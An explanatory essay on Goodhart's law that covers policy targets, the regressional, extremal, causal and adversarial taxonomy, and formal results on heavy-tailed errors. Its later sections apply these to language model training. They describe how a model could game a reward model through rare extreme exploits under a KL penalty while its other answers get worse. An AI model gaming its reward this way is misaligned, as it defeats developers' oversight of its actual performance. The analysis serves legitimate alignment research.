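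Davies prefers Goodhart's own sentence because it is about regularities. He thinks the law applies to proxies, which are useful only while their relation to something else holds. Managers who measure the output they want may measure it inaccurately, but he considers that a different problem. He would describe "teaching to the test", in the bad sense, as "not testing the right thing".

*Notes on Targeting* (2023) makes a similar distinction between ultimate targets and intermediate ones, which are only steps towards them. Waiting time in an emergency department is an intermediate target, since the ultimate aim is patients' well-being. A target for the number of operations may lead surgeons to do many simple ones instead of a long, complex one. Such targets have a poor record, and governments often drop them.

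One of Davies's readers replied that people can count only the smallpox cases that someone detects or reports. An official could reduce detected cases by testing less, and reported cases by threatening anyone who reports one. On this view, the count is a proxy after all, and M differs from G even when they have the same name.

The history of smallpox supports part of this reply. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease, governments reported about 130,000 cases, while later estimates put the true number at 10 to 15 million. The campaign sent teams to search for cases and offered rewards to people who reported them, and outside commissions checked each country before declaring it free of the disease. The count became much more accurate during the campaign. So a direct measure can remain reliable as a target, at least when the people running the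 programme have good reason to find every case.

Education is a harder case for Davies's argument. Another reader agreed that teaching to the test means testing the wrong thing, but thought it impossible to test what people want education to accomplish, especially across a whole society. If a school can't measure the output itself, advice to do so is of little use.

Davies, following the management theorist Stafford Beer, advises managers to agree on the output they want and the resources available, and leave the rest to the people doing the work. In Davies's view, a manager who worries about Goodhart's law is probably managing her staff in too much detail because she doesn't trust them. Strathern also connects audit with a loss of trust. She quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who says that institutions that don't trust their staff can end up bringing in inspectors and then having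 to inspect the inspectors.

Davies concedes that hardly any manager can hand over the work to people she trusts completely. He recommends that the others use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, treat a bad figure as a reason to investigate, and attach no large reward or penalty to the results.

### Inflation as a target

Inflation targeting is a good test of the disagreement, because a central bank is publicly judged on a single figure. In 1990 New Zealand's government and central bank agreed on a target range for inflation of 0–2% a year. Inflation had been above 10% for much of the previous two decades, and by the end of 1991 it was inside the range. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, after its experience with sterling M3. Inflation was much closer than the money supply to what the Bank of England wanted to control.

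An inflation target does not guarantee low inflation. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, when the target was 2%. But that failure is evidence that the measure still worked. The government's statisticians published the figure even though it embarrassed the central bank, and households could see that prices were rising fast.

It is less certain that targets caused the earlier fall in inflation. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003), Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell further in the first group, but it had also started higher. After allowing for this, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit from the targets. Their study also gives no sign that making inflation a target made it a worse measure of rising prices, which matters more for Strathern's claim.

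A price index is an imperfect measure. Statisticians have to choose which goods to include and how to treat a phone that costs the same as last year's but has a better camera. A central bank cannot exploit these choices as long as somebody else makes them. One of Davies's readers observes that there would be obvious problems if the bank compiled the figures it was held accountable for.

Argentina shows what can happen when a government controls a figure and benefits from keeping it low. In 2007, the government took over producing the consumer price index. It had to pay more on much of its debt whenever the index rose, although inflation was not a formal target. For several years, official inflation was around 10% while independent estimates were above 20%. The index was supposed to measure inflation directly, but it still failed in Strathern's sense. This counts against Davies's view that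 only proxies can be gamed.

Even a price index that no one manipulates can stop tracking what people ultimately want. Another of Davies's readers suggests that the relation between 2% inflation and a good economy may be collapsing because central banks have put pressure on it. Goodhart (2006) explored whether his law could help explain the euro area's experience with inflation. A collapse would be hard to identify, because successful control can hide a relation, as with Friedman's thermostat. Economists may then learn less from inflation about whether spending is too high or too low, although the index measures prices as well as before.

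## Four ways a proxy can fail

If inflation becomes a poorer guide to the economy, an economist cannot tell from that alone what went wrong. Companies may have reacted to the target, the economy may have moved outside the range she studied, or the original relation may have been partly luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) try to separate such mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, because people call all of them "Goodhart's law". Their paper expands "Goodhart Taxonomy", a forum post in which Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposed four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

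In their basic set-up, someone wants a high G but can see only M, and accepts every option whose M is above some cut-off. They call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relation between G and M collapse.

### Regressional failure

Anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for a high discrepancy. Take a college that admits students by exam mark. A mark, M, is the student's ability, G, plus her luck on the day, D, so the causal picture is

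ability → mark ← luck.

The students with the highest marks tend to be able, but they also tend to have been lucky.

How much of a high mark is real depends on how much ability and luck vary. Suppose that G and D, measured from their averages, are independent and normally distributed. Then

cov(G, M) = var(G) and var(M) = var(G) + var(D).

Let k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(D)), and let R = G − kM, the part of ability that the mark does not account for. The covariance of R with M is var(G) − k × var(M), which is zero. Since R and M are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so R averages zero among students with any given mark. Because G = kM + R,

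expected G, given M = m, is m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(D)).

If ability and luck vary equally, ability accounts for half of any excess in the mark. Students who score 20 marks above average are, on average, 10 marks above it in ability. If the variance of luck is three times that of ability, they are only 5 marks above it.

Choosing more strictly still helps. Suppose ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 marks. The top tenth of students score about 25 marks above average and are about 12 above it in ability. For the top hundredth, the figures are 38 and 19. The college overestimates the second group by more, but it also gets better students. Regressional failure therefore reduces the gain from selection but does not, by itself, make stricter selection harmful. If the college could see ability directly, the top tenth it chose would be 18 marks above average in ability, and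 the top hundredth 27.

This conclusion does not need ability and luck to be completely unrelated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow goal and discrepancy to have a covariance c, which changes the factor k to

(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(D) + 2c).

The factor is negative only if c is below −var(G). More able students would then have got lower marks from the start, and no college would have used the exam. The assumption of a normal distribution matters more, because a discrepancy with heavy tails can make further selection useless.

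Decision analysts call the same effect the optimiser's curse, a name that seems to come from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a manager chooses between three projects that are all worth zero, and her estimates are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so if she picks that project she should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such projects, the expected disappointment is about two.

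Real differences between the projects reduce the disappointment but do not remove it. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best of three projects 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave the expected disappointment as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found an error.

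The manager can avoid the disappointment by shrinking each estimate towards the average, as the formula does. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) recommend a Bayesian estimate of this kind in *Embedded Agency*. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change their ranking, so the manager chooses the same project but expects less from it. If some are noisier than others, her choice can change. For example, one applicant might score 20 marks above average on a short test where luck has three times the variance of ability, while another scores 12 above average on a long exam where luck has a third of the variance of ability. Their expected abilities are 5 and 9 marks above average, so the college should take the second.

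Shrinking requires knowing roughly how large the errors are. An alternative is to choose the winner with one set of data and estimate its value with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections for experiments in which a company picks the treatment that did best. Cross-fitting, which splits the data this way and then swaps the roles of the parts, works best when the treatments are similar. Methods that repeatedly resample the data often do well when the treatments differ moderately.

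None of this makes the college's students better. The college needs a proxy with less error to do that. Manheim suggests, for example, that a basketball coach could replace height with a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience.

### Extremal failure

People usually learn how a proxy relates to a goal from ordinary cases, and then use the proxy to look for extraordinary ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. A straight line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary players would have predicted that he would be superb at basketball.

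The causal picture can have the same arrows at the extreme as elsewhere, but with a different strength or even direction. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which this can happen. In "model insufficiency", one relation holds everywhere but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose that pupils who do h hours of homework a night gain

10h − h² marks.

A school that has seen only pupils who do up to two hours of homework will find gains of 0, 9 and 16 marks for zero, one and two hours, which lie close to a straight line with a slope of 8 marks per hour. If it then offers places to the applicants who do the most homework, it may get pupils who do eight hours. The line predicts a gain of 64 marks for them, but they gain 16, the same as pupils who do two hours.

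The other way is a "change in regime", where a different process takes over beyond some point. Wadlow grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder, so we would have learned little about him from studying more healthy players. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Above that point, the same reading goes with more damage.

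Regressional and extremal failure can both occur without anyone gaming the proxy. A college's admissions policy does not affect a student's luck, and coaches' selection criteria did not affect Wadlow's height. But extremal failure can make further selection harmful. In the homework example, pupils gain most at five hours, so a school that selects for more than five gets worse results.

Shrinking the estimates by a fixed factor would not help the school, because eight hours would still rank above five. The school could collect data on pupils who do more homework, or raise its cut-off in small steps and check pupils' actual gains each time. Manheim likewise advises, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, checking against something external before moving quickly beyond the range of the data. A third approach is to stop short of the extreme. One version, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor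 calls quantilisation, picks at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking the top one.

### Causal failure

Causal failure arises when someone changes the proxy or one of its causes. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but a coach who gives his team thick-soled shoes will make them taller without making them play better. A college that admits students by exam mark is not intervening in this way, because it is choosing among people whose marks already exist.

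Garrabrant's post defines causal Goodhart narrowly, as the case where the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy may do nothing for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant define it more broadly, to include any intervention that changes the relation between the two, and they describe three forms.

In the first form, someone intervenes on a shared cause:

goal ← shared cause → proxy.

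Their example is a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. If she trains her pupils in taking tests, she changes one cause of the correlation. Suppose each score is the sum of test-taking skill and something specific to that test, and that the two parts vary equally. The correlation is then 0.5. If the training brings every pupil up to the same level of skill, the correlation falls to zero, although scores on both tests have probably risen. The teacher has done no harm, but she can no longer use one test to predict the other.

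The second form is an intervention on something between the goal and the proxy:

goal → intermediary → proxy.

A help line might judge its agents by callers' ratings, because callers whose problems are solved are pleased and give high ratings. If the company sends every caller a gift voucher, callers may be pleased even if nobody has solved their problem. Ratings then go up while the number of solved problems stays the same.

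In the third form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy directly, such as when a teacher changes her pupils' grades. The changed grades contain no information about what the pupils know.

A mistaken belief about causes does not always lead to causal failure. The college that prefers pupils with high grades overlooks that easy classes also raise grades. But it only uses grades to select pupils and does not change the grades, so Manheim and Garrabrant would count the easy classes as an extra source of error. This error makes regressional failure worse, or produces extremal failure if it behaves differently among the highest grades.

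Preventing causal failure requires finding out whether changing the proxy changes the goal, ideally by experiment. A coach could give the shoes to half the team. Manheim thinks causal mistakes are harder to avoid than regressional or extremal ones, because an experiment on one factor may reveal little about what happens when several change together. Caution may not help either, since people trying to limit side effects have to predict them with the same mistaken model. His example is killing birds because they eat crops. The birds also eat insects that damage the crops, and the harm from killing them may not show until much later.

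### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, another agent with its own aims exploits someone's reliance on the proxy. The agent may do so by causing any of the other three failures. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents that act on their own initiative from those prompted by an incentive.

They call the first group adversarial misalignment. The behavior their formal model describes is easy to miss in practice because nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a council hiring a road builder scores each bid by adding the quality of the work to the polish of the presentation. An adviser who wants his friends to win the contract draws up the shortlist. He includes friends with polished bids and strangers with clumsy ones, and leaves out everyone else.

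If half of the bidders are friends, half have polished bids, and the two traits are unrelated, half of the shortlist will be strangers, so it will look fair. The council then honestly picks the bid with the highest score. Polish raises the score, so the winning bid will usually be polished, and every polished bid on the list comes from a friend. In the paper's notation, the council's measure is the council's goal plus X, where X is polish, and the adviser selects for his own goal multiplied by X. Manheim and Garrabrant name this model after Campbell's law, although most of Campbell's cases involve rewards or threats.

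*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the case of Enron, an American energy company. Some electricity markets set prices with a publicly known formula, so a company that owns power plants or lines can schedule maintenance for times when a shortage will raise the price. Enron did this legally.

When an incentive prompts the agent's behavior, the failure is called a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the number of cobras rose. Breeding had not affected the relation between dead cobras and live ones until the reward made it profitable. This is the normal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive by changing the causal relationships.

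In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects. In Campbell's rumour, the contractors who taught only the lowest-scoring pupils profited from regressional failure, because some of those scores were low just because of bad luck.

Besides secret and random measures, Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which the people designing a measure imagine in advance how they would cheat it. Doing this might have helped the officials in the cobra story foresee the snake farms.

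### How well the scheme holds up

The types overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that they often occur together. Manheim describes a teacher who gives marks for asking questions after noticing that pupils who ask them learn more. Some pupils always asked a lot because they were talkative, so the number of questions contained error even before the reward. This is a regressional failure. If curiosity caused both the questions and the learning, rewarding questions will not produce learning, which is a causal failure. Pupils who ask pointless questions to get marks add an adversarial failure, and once questions take up most of the lesson, there is also an extremal failure. Telling these apart still helps the teacher, because counting questions in secret would stop the pointless ones but would not make anyone more curious.

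The types overlap partly because their definitions are about different things. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that some of the types are statistical while the adversarial one is defined by who acts, which makes it hard to show that the list is complete or that its types are mutually exclusive. Its author came to accept the list as the best anyone could realistically do.

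Manheim later revised the scheme. His *Multiparty Dynamics* paper lists four single-agent failures: regressional failure, the two kinds of extremal failure, and causal failure. It moves the adversarial cases to a separate list of failures that involve several agents, some of which involve no hostility. In "accidental steering", several fishing fleets each take a catch that would be safe on its own, but their combined catch makes the fish population collapse. In another case, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Replying to the forum post, Manheim says that failures with several agents are single-agent failures with a different cause. This seems an improvement, because it separates how a proxy fails from who made it fail.

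The same post argues that regressional failure should not count as Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average, even among the tallest, height is as good a guide at the top as it is lower down. The exam example partly supports this. Half of any excess in the mark is real, whether the student is 10 or 40 marks above average. But the correlation falls within the selected group, from 0.71 among all students to about 0.38 in the top tenth and 0.30 in the top hundredth, because the marks in those groups differ so little. So regressional failure meets Manheim and Garrabrant's definition only if "relationship" means correlation. It is still worth including because people who forget it will expect too much of high scorers.

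*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, classifies failures differently. It sorts them first by what the decision-maker got wrong about the causal diagram: which things affect which (structure), how strongly and in what form (function), or how much chance varies (randomness). It then sorts them by whether she learned something false, learned something that went out of date, or overlooked the effects of her own action. In this scheme, causal failure is an error of structure, extremal failure is an error of function, and adversarial failure is one way for knowledge to go out of date.

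These categories are not always easy to apply either. Mateusz lists the belief that a little alcohol is good for health as an error of function. But the belief arose partly because many non-drinkers used to drink heavily, and ignoring that history seems at least as much an error of structure.

The two schemes also differ on whether a Goodhart failure requires a mistake. For Mateusz, it always does. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal failure does not, and give the example of a company that builds many windmills where its model predicts strong winds. The windmills slow the wind and break the old relation, even if the company knew they would. But a company that knew would have allowed for the slower wind and not built too many. Its case falls under Goodhart's law if the law is about relations that break down, but not if it is about decisions that turn out badly. In his own post on non-adversarial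 failures, Manheim agrees with Mateusz, calling causal failure "always a mistake of understanding".

Distinguishing the types is most useful when they predict different results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which AI systems pursued a proxy and the goal first improved, then got worse. If the goal and errors were normally distributed, regressional failure alone would have kept the goal rising, so it cannot fully explain the decline. The paper attributes the decline mainly to extremal failure, though it did not test for that separately, and it acknowledges that the errors may not have been normally distributed.

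## The formal statement: when optimising a proxy stops helping the goal

When a proxy's errors are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, though by less than the proxy suggests. Other kinds of error can wipe out the benefit of selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends largely on how often very large errors occur. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa had reached much the same conclusion in a 2023 forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*

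El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as

M = G + D,

where G is the goal and D is the discrepancy. Someone keeps the options in the top fraction α of M and discards the rest. As α shrinks towards zero, what happens to the average of G among the options that remain, and to the correlation between G and M? Most of their theorems assume that G and D are independent, so that a good option is no more likely than a bad one to have a large error.

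In *weak Goodhart*, further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, and in *strong Goodhart* it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) identify the weak case by a correlation near zero between proxy and goal, and the strong case by a negative one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) added *benign Goodhart*, in which the correlation goes to zero but the average goal still climbs towards its maximum. They also redefined "weak" to mean that the average goal stays below its maximum, and "strong" to mean that it sinks to its minimum. A goal that rises and then falls back to its starting level is therefore strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one. Below, "weak" means that further optimisation is useless, "strong" that it is harmful, and "benign" that it is still useful.

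### Two exams

Suppose that students' ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that there are two exams. The first is the college exam described earlier, in which luck varies as much as ability. The second measures ability exactly, except that a computer fault adds ten points to one paper in a thousand, regardless of who wrote it.

| Share of students kept | Luck: mean ability | Luck: correlation | Fault: mean ability | Fault: correlation |
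|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.30 | 2.4 | −0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 1.00 |

The correlation between a proxy and the goal can fall sharply among those selected without selection having done harm. In the exam with luck, the correlation between marks and ability falls from 0.71 to 0.25 in the top 0.1%, yet those students are much more able than the top 10%. The top 0.1% of any normal distribution lie on average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Marks have a standard deviation of √2, so these students score on average 4.76 points above the mean, and half of that is due to ability.

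The exam with the fault looks better at first, with an overall correlation of 0.95. Ten extra points put nearly every faulty paper at the top. In the top 1%, a tenth of the places go to students with faulty papers, whose average ability is zero, and the rest go to students who average 2.7. Mean ability there is 0.9 × 2.7, or about 2.4. In the top 0.1%, faulty papers fill nearly every place, and mean ability drops to zero.

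Even stricter selection helps again. Everyone left has the same ten extra points, so a student can only get further ahead by being more able, and the top 0.01% are the most able tenth of those with faulty papers. The failure is temporary because the error never exceeds ten points. For selection to stay useless however strict it gets, higher and higher marks must remain more likely to come from error than from ability, which is why the theorems about lasting failure require heavy-tailed errors.

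The correlations in the last column show how well the marks rank the selected students, not whether selection has raised mean ability. The correlation is −0.77 when mean ability is close to its best, because the highest marks in the top 1% belong to ordinary students with faulty papers. It is 1.00 when mean ability is zero, because the marks rank the selected students perfectly even though, as a group, they are no better than average.

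### Why the tail matters

If one student has an ability of 1 and another has an ability of 0, the first needs luck of at least m − 1 to reach a mark of m, and the second needs at least m. How much more likely the first student is to reach that mark depends on the shape of the distribution of luck.

If luck has a standard normal distribution, she is 17 times as likely to reach a mark of 3, and 110 times as likely to reach a mark of 5. If luck is exponential with an average of 1, so that the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, she is 2.7 times as likely to reach either mark. If luck follows a power law, with a chance of exceeding x of 1/x^2.5 for x above 1, she is 2.8 times as likely to reach 3, 1.7 times as likely to reach 5, and barely more likely to reach 100.

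The exponential distribution is therefore the dividing line. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. When luck has a lighter tail than the exponential, raising the bar increasingly favours the abler student. When it has a regular heavy tail, such as a power law, raising the bar eventually cuts both students' chances by nearly the same proportion, so the people who pass come to resemble an ordinary sample.

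El-Mhamdi and Hoang work this out for particular distributions. In their first case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential. Once the bar passes 1, raising it no longer changes the mix of people who pass, so the correlation among them is exactly zero and their average goal stays constant. With an average discrepancy of 0.1, the average goal levels off at 0.9 when the top 10% remain, so weak Goodhart does little damage in this case.

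When goal and discrepancy are both normal, the correlation goes to zero, but very slowly. Let ε be the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. For very small α, the correlation is roughly

1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α))).

In the exam with luck, halving the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.13 would require selecting one student in a trillion instead of one in a thousand. That student would have an expected ability of about 5.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called this a very weak form of Goodhart's law, and Majka and El-Mhamdi now call it benign.

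Strong Goodhart appears when the goal is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 but the discrepancy follows a power law with a finite variance. Suppose the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x is (0.01/x)^2.5 for x above 0.01. Across all options, the goal and proxy have a correlation of 0.999, and the top 1% of options by proxy have an average goal value of 0.99. But the top four in a million average 0.64, and the top four in a hundred million average 0.52, barely above the 0.5 average of options picked at random.

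The correlation also turns negative because, with this power law, discrepancies above x average 5/3 of x. To reach a proxy of 10, an option with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9. The options that reach it have an average discrepancy of 15, and so an average proxy of 16. An option with a goal of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10, and those that reach it have an average proxy of 16.7. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher proxies on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this correlation can reach about −0.5 even when the discrepancy is tiny overall.

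If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. If the discrepancy has the lighter tail, the correlation rises towards 1 and stricter selection works better. If it has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually becomes negative, though this may require very strict selection. In one calculation, the average value of the goal began to fall only when selection kept about one option in four million.

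Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results for whole classes of distributions, assuming that G and D are independent and that G has a finite average. As the bar rises, the average goal returns to its unselected level if D is "subexponential" and G's tail is thinner than D's by more than a factor proportional to the bar. Subexponential is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed, and means that when two draws have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. If D's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and G has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit.

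The theorem also applies to a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open, in which the discrepancy is log-normal. Their computations suggested that the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they warned that the computations might be unreliable. A log-normal distribution is subexponential, so even if the second rise is real, the average goal must eventually return to its value without selection.

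Under independence, selection cannot leave the average goal below that level. An abler student is at least as likely as a less able one to pass any bar, so no bar favours the less able. The harm in strong Goodhart is therefore losing the gains from milder selection. Thomas and Kwa call this outcome "catastrophic". In a reply under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, they explain that they chose the word by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task becomes about as bad as chance at an old one.

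### How strict is too strict?

A theorem about the limit as α goes to zero can mislead someone who selects one option in a hundred. In the exam with the faulty papers, the average ability of the selected students eventually grows without bound as α shrinks, but a college that took the top 0.1% would get students of average ability. In the power-law example, the limit is as bad as selecting at random, yet keeping the top 1% would give almost the best result possible.

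El-Mhamdi and Hoang do offer a rule of thumb for finite selection. If the overall correlation is ρ, they suggest that keeping a smaller share than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would then allow a selector to discard only about half of the options, and safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from particular heavy-tailed cases, and it is far too cautious elsewhere. In the exam with the faulty papers it would stop at the top third, when mean ability goes on rising until just under 1% of students remain. With independent normal errors, there is no reason to stop at all.

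The correlation between a proxy and the goal is not enough to predict when optimising the proxy will stop helping, because two proxies with the same correlation can have error distributions with very different tails. Anyone selecting by the proxy would also need to know something about its largest errors, which are rare in the data.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. In a review appended to Thomas and Kwa's post, the reviewer objects that people usually worry about proxies that work in ordinary conditions but fail in others. For example, smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but they wouldn't be in a world where lifelike models of people far outnumber real people. The reviewer doubts that such errors behave like random noise added to the goal.

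Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. This makes little difference for normal distributions, as their version of the shrinkage formula already suggested. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal still rises without limit while the correlation goes to zero, so Goodhart's law remains benign.

When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, dependence between it and the goal can make the outcome much worse. In one example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies are most likely where the goal is close to zero. In one version of this example, the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x is 1/x². A proxy above 20 then occurs about once in 400 cases, and the average goal in those cases is about 0.0025. As the threshold rises, the average goal approaches zero, the worst possible value.

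They add that the goal falls faster when the tail of the discrepancy is lighter. The apparent conflict with the earlier results comes from how strictness is measured. They measure it by the height of the bar, and fewer options pass a given bar when the tail is lighter. If we instead measure strictness by the share of options kept, the tail makes no difference in the limit, because the average goal among the top fraction α is approximately α in every version of the example.

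El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further and construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the usual statistics would not show a problem. But the discrepancy's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest, so strict selection favours those options.

Dependence can also make a proxy fail without heavy tails, as in an example from Kwa and colleagues. Suppose students within one point of average ability have luck with a standard deviation of two points, and everyone else gets exactly the mark they deserve. The top 14% then have a mean ability of about 0.57 points above average, and the top 0.13% only 0.41, because ordinary students with good luck take nearly all the places from excellent ones. In the limit, mean ability goes to one, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because at very high cutoffs the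 abler of the ordinary students are much more likely to get in. Their point still holds, because mean ability never rises above one.

These constructions prove only that harm is possible. A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is a little closer to practice. An app recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever she has been shown. The developers test 100,000 versions of the app on a model of the user that gives her original taste the weight of 50 recommendations, when its true weight is five. Test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with her actual satisfaction, but the version with the best score gives her a satisfaction of 986, while another version would have given her 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real apps, but it shows how a small mistake about people's reactions can produce extreme discrepancies between the proxy and the goal.

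### A penalty for straying

People who train language models apply optimisation pressure differently. They start with a model that already writes reasonable answers and train it to increase a proxy, the score from a separate reward model trained to predict human judgements. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the score, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

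The penalty is based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to an answer x, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over all answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. Training then aims for the highest value of

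average reward − β × KL(P‖Q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this does not work if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, so that one in a billion of the starting model's answers gets more than 1,000. If a trained model behaves the same way except that 1% of its answers get more than 1,000, its average reward rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 gets more than a million, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003.

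The model can get arbitrarily high reward for an arbitrarily small penalty by making the extreme answers rarer and more extreme. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, performance on the goal hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. This doesn't work when the chance of a reward exceeding x is e⁻ˣ. Both of these changes would then produce a divergence of about 10.

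When goal and error are independent and both have tails lighter than any exponential, the penalty does its job. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an amount proportional to e^(M/β). Since M = G + D,

e^(M/β) = e^(G/β) × e^(D/β),

and the part that depends on the error does not affect the distribution of the goal. If the goal starts out standard normal, its average under the best policy is 1/β, so a weaker penalty always gives a better result. Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light-tailed errors, which seems slightly too broad. With an exponential error and a small β, the model can gain unlimited reward from errors alone, and no best policy exists.

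The heavy-tailed result shows that policies with high reward, low divergence and no benefit exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case performance on the goal might improve too. They are more worried about training that holds divergence near a fixed value. The model can then still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may keep divergence down by letting its other answers get worse.

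One remedy is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But the goal may be heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the program has no incentive to increase its largest gains or limit its largest losses, which matter most.

### Are real discrepancies heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's text looked approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous.

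Samples of this size reveal little about errors that occur once in a million answers, so they also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best string they found scored about 2.2, not far above ordinary answers, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a model could give only the top one in 600,000 of its ordinary answers.

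This is the most direct evidence in these papers about real tails, and it suggests that they are light. But it comes from two fairly small models, and a stronger search might have found higher scores. It also concerns the whole score rather than the error, and a light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely but does not rule it out. If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain why the goal got worse in experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depend on the goal.

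El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect heavy tails to be common because they occur in language, networks and financial markets, and because feedback between a system and its users can create them. They admit this part of their argument is speculative. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which real tasks have heavy-tailed errors.

Strictly speaking, many discrepancies cannot be heavy-tailed. A mark out of 100 has a maximum, and a model that reads texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the errors look heavy-tailed over the range that selection can reach. The error in the faulty exam papers was bounded but still large enough to ruin the top 0.1%.

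### Harm from overfitting

The goal can also get worse for reasons unrelated to rare large errors. In a 2022 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that pursuing a proxy very efficiently often makes the goal much worse, which he called a "strong version of Goodhart's law". He based it on overfitting. A model's accuracy on its training data is a proxy for its accuracy on new data. At first both improve, but then the model begins to fit accidental features of the training data, and its accuracy on new data can fall.

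He therefore uses "strong" differently from El-Mhamdi and Hoang. He means that the goal can end up worse than with no optimisation at all, which is impossible in their model when goal and discrepancy are independent. He offers an analogy rather than a theorem, and overfitting does not always get worse as models become more powerful. In his illustration, a curve with ten adjustable parameters passed through ten data points but swung wildly between them, while a curve with 10,000 parameters passed through the same points smoothly.

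### A limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the theorems on tails to argue for a limit on how far companies optimise general-purpose AI. A trained model never satisfies its training objective perfectly, because data, computing power and model capacity are limited, and the objective never perfectly captures what its developers want. Nobody can measure the tail of the resulting discrepancy, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" and that nobody can predict when it will begin.

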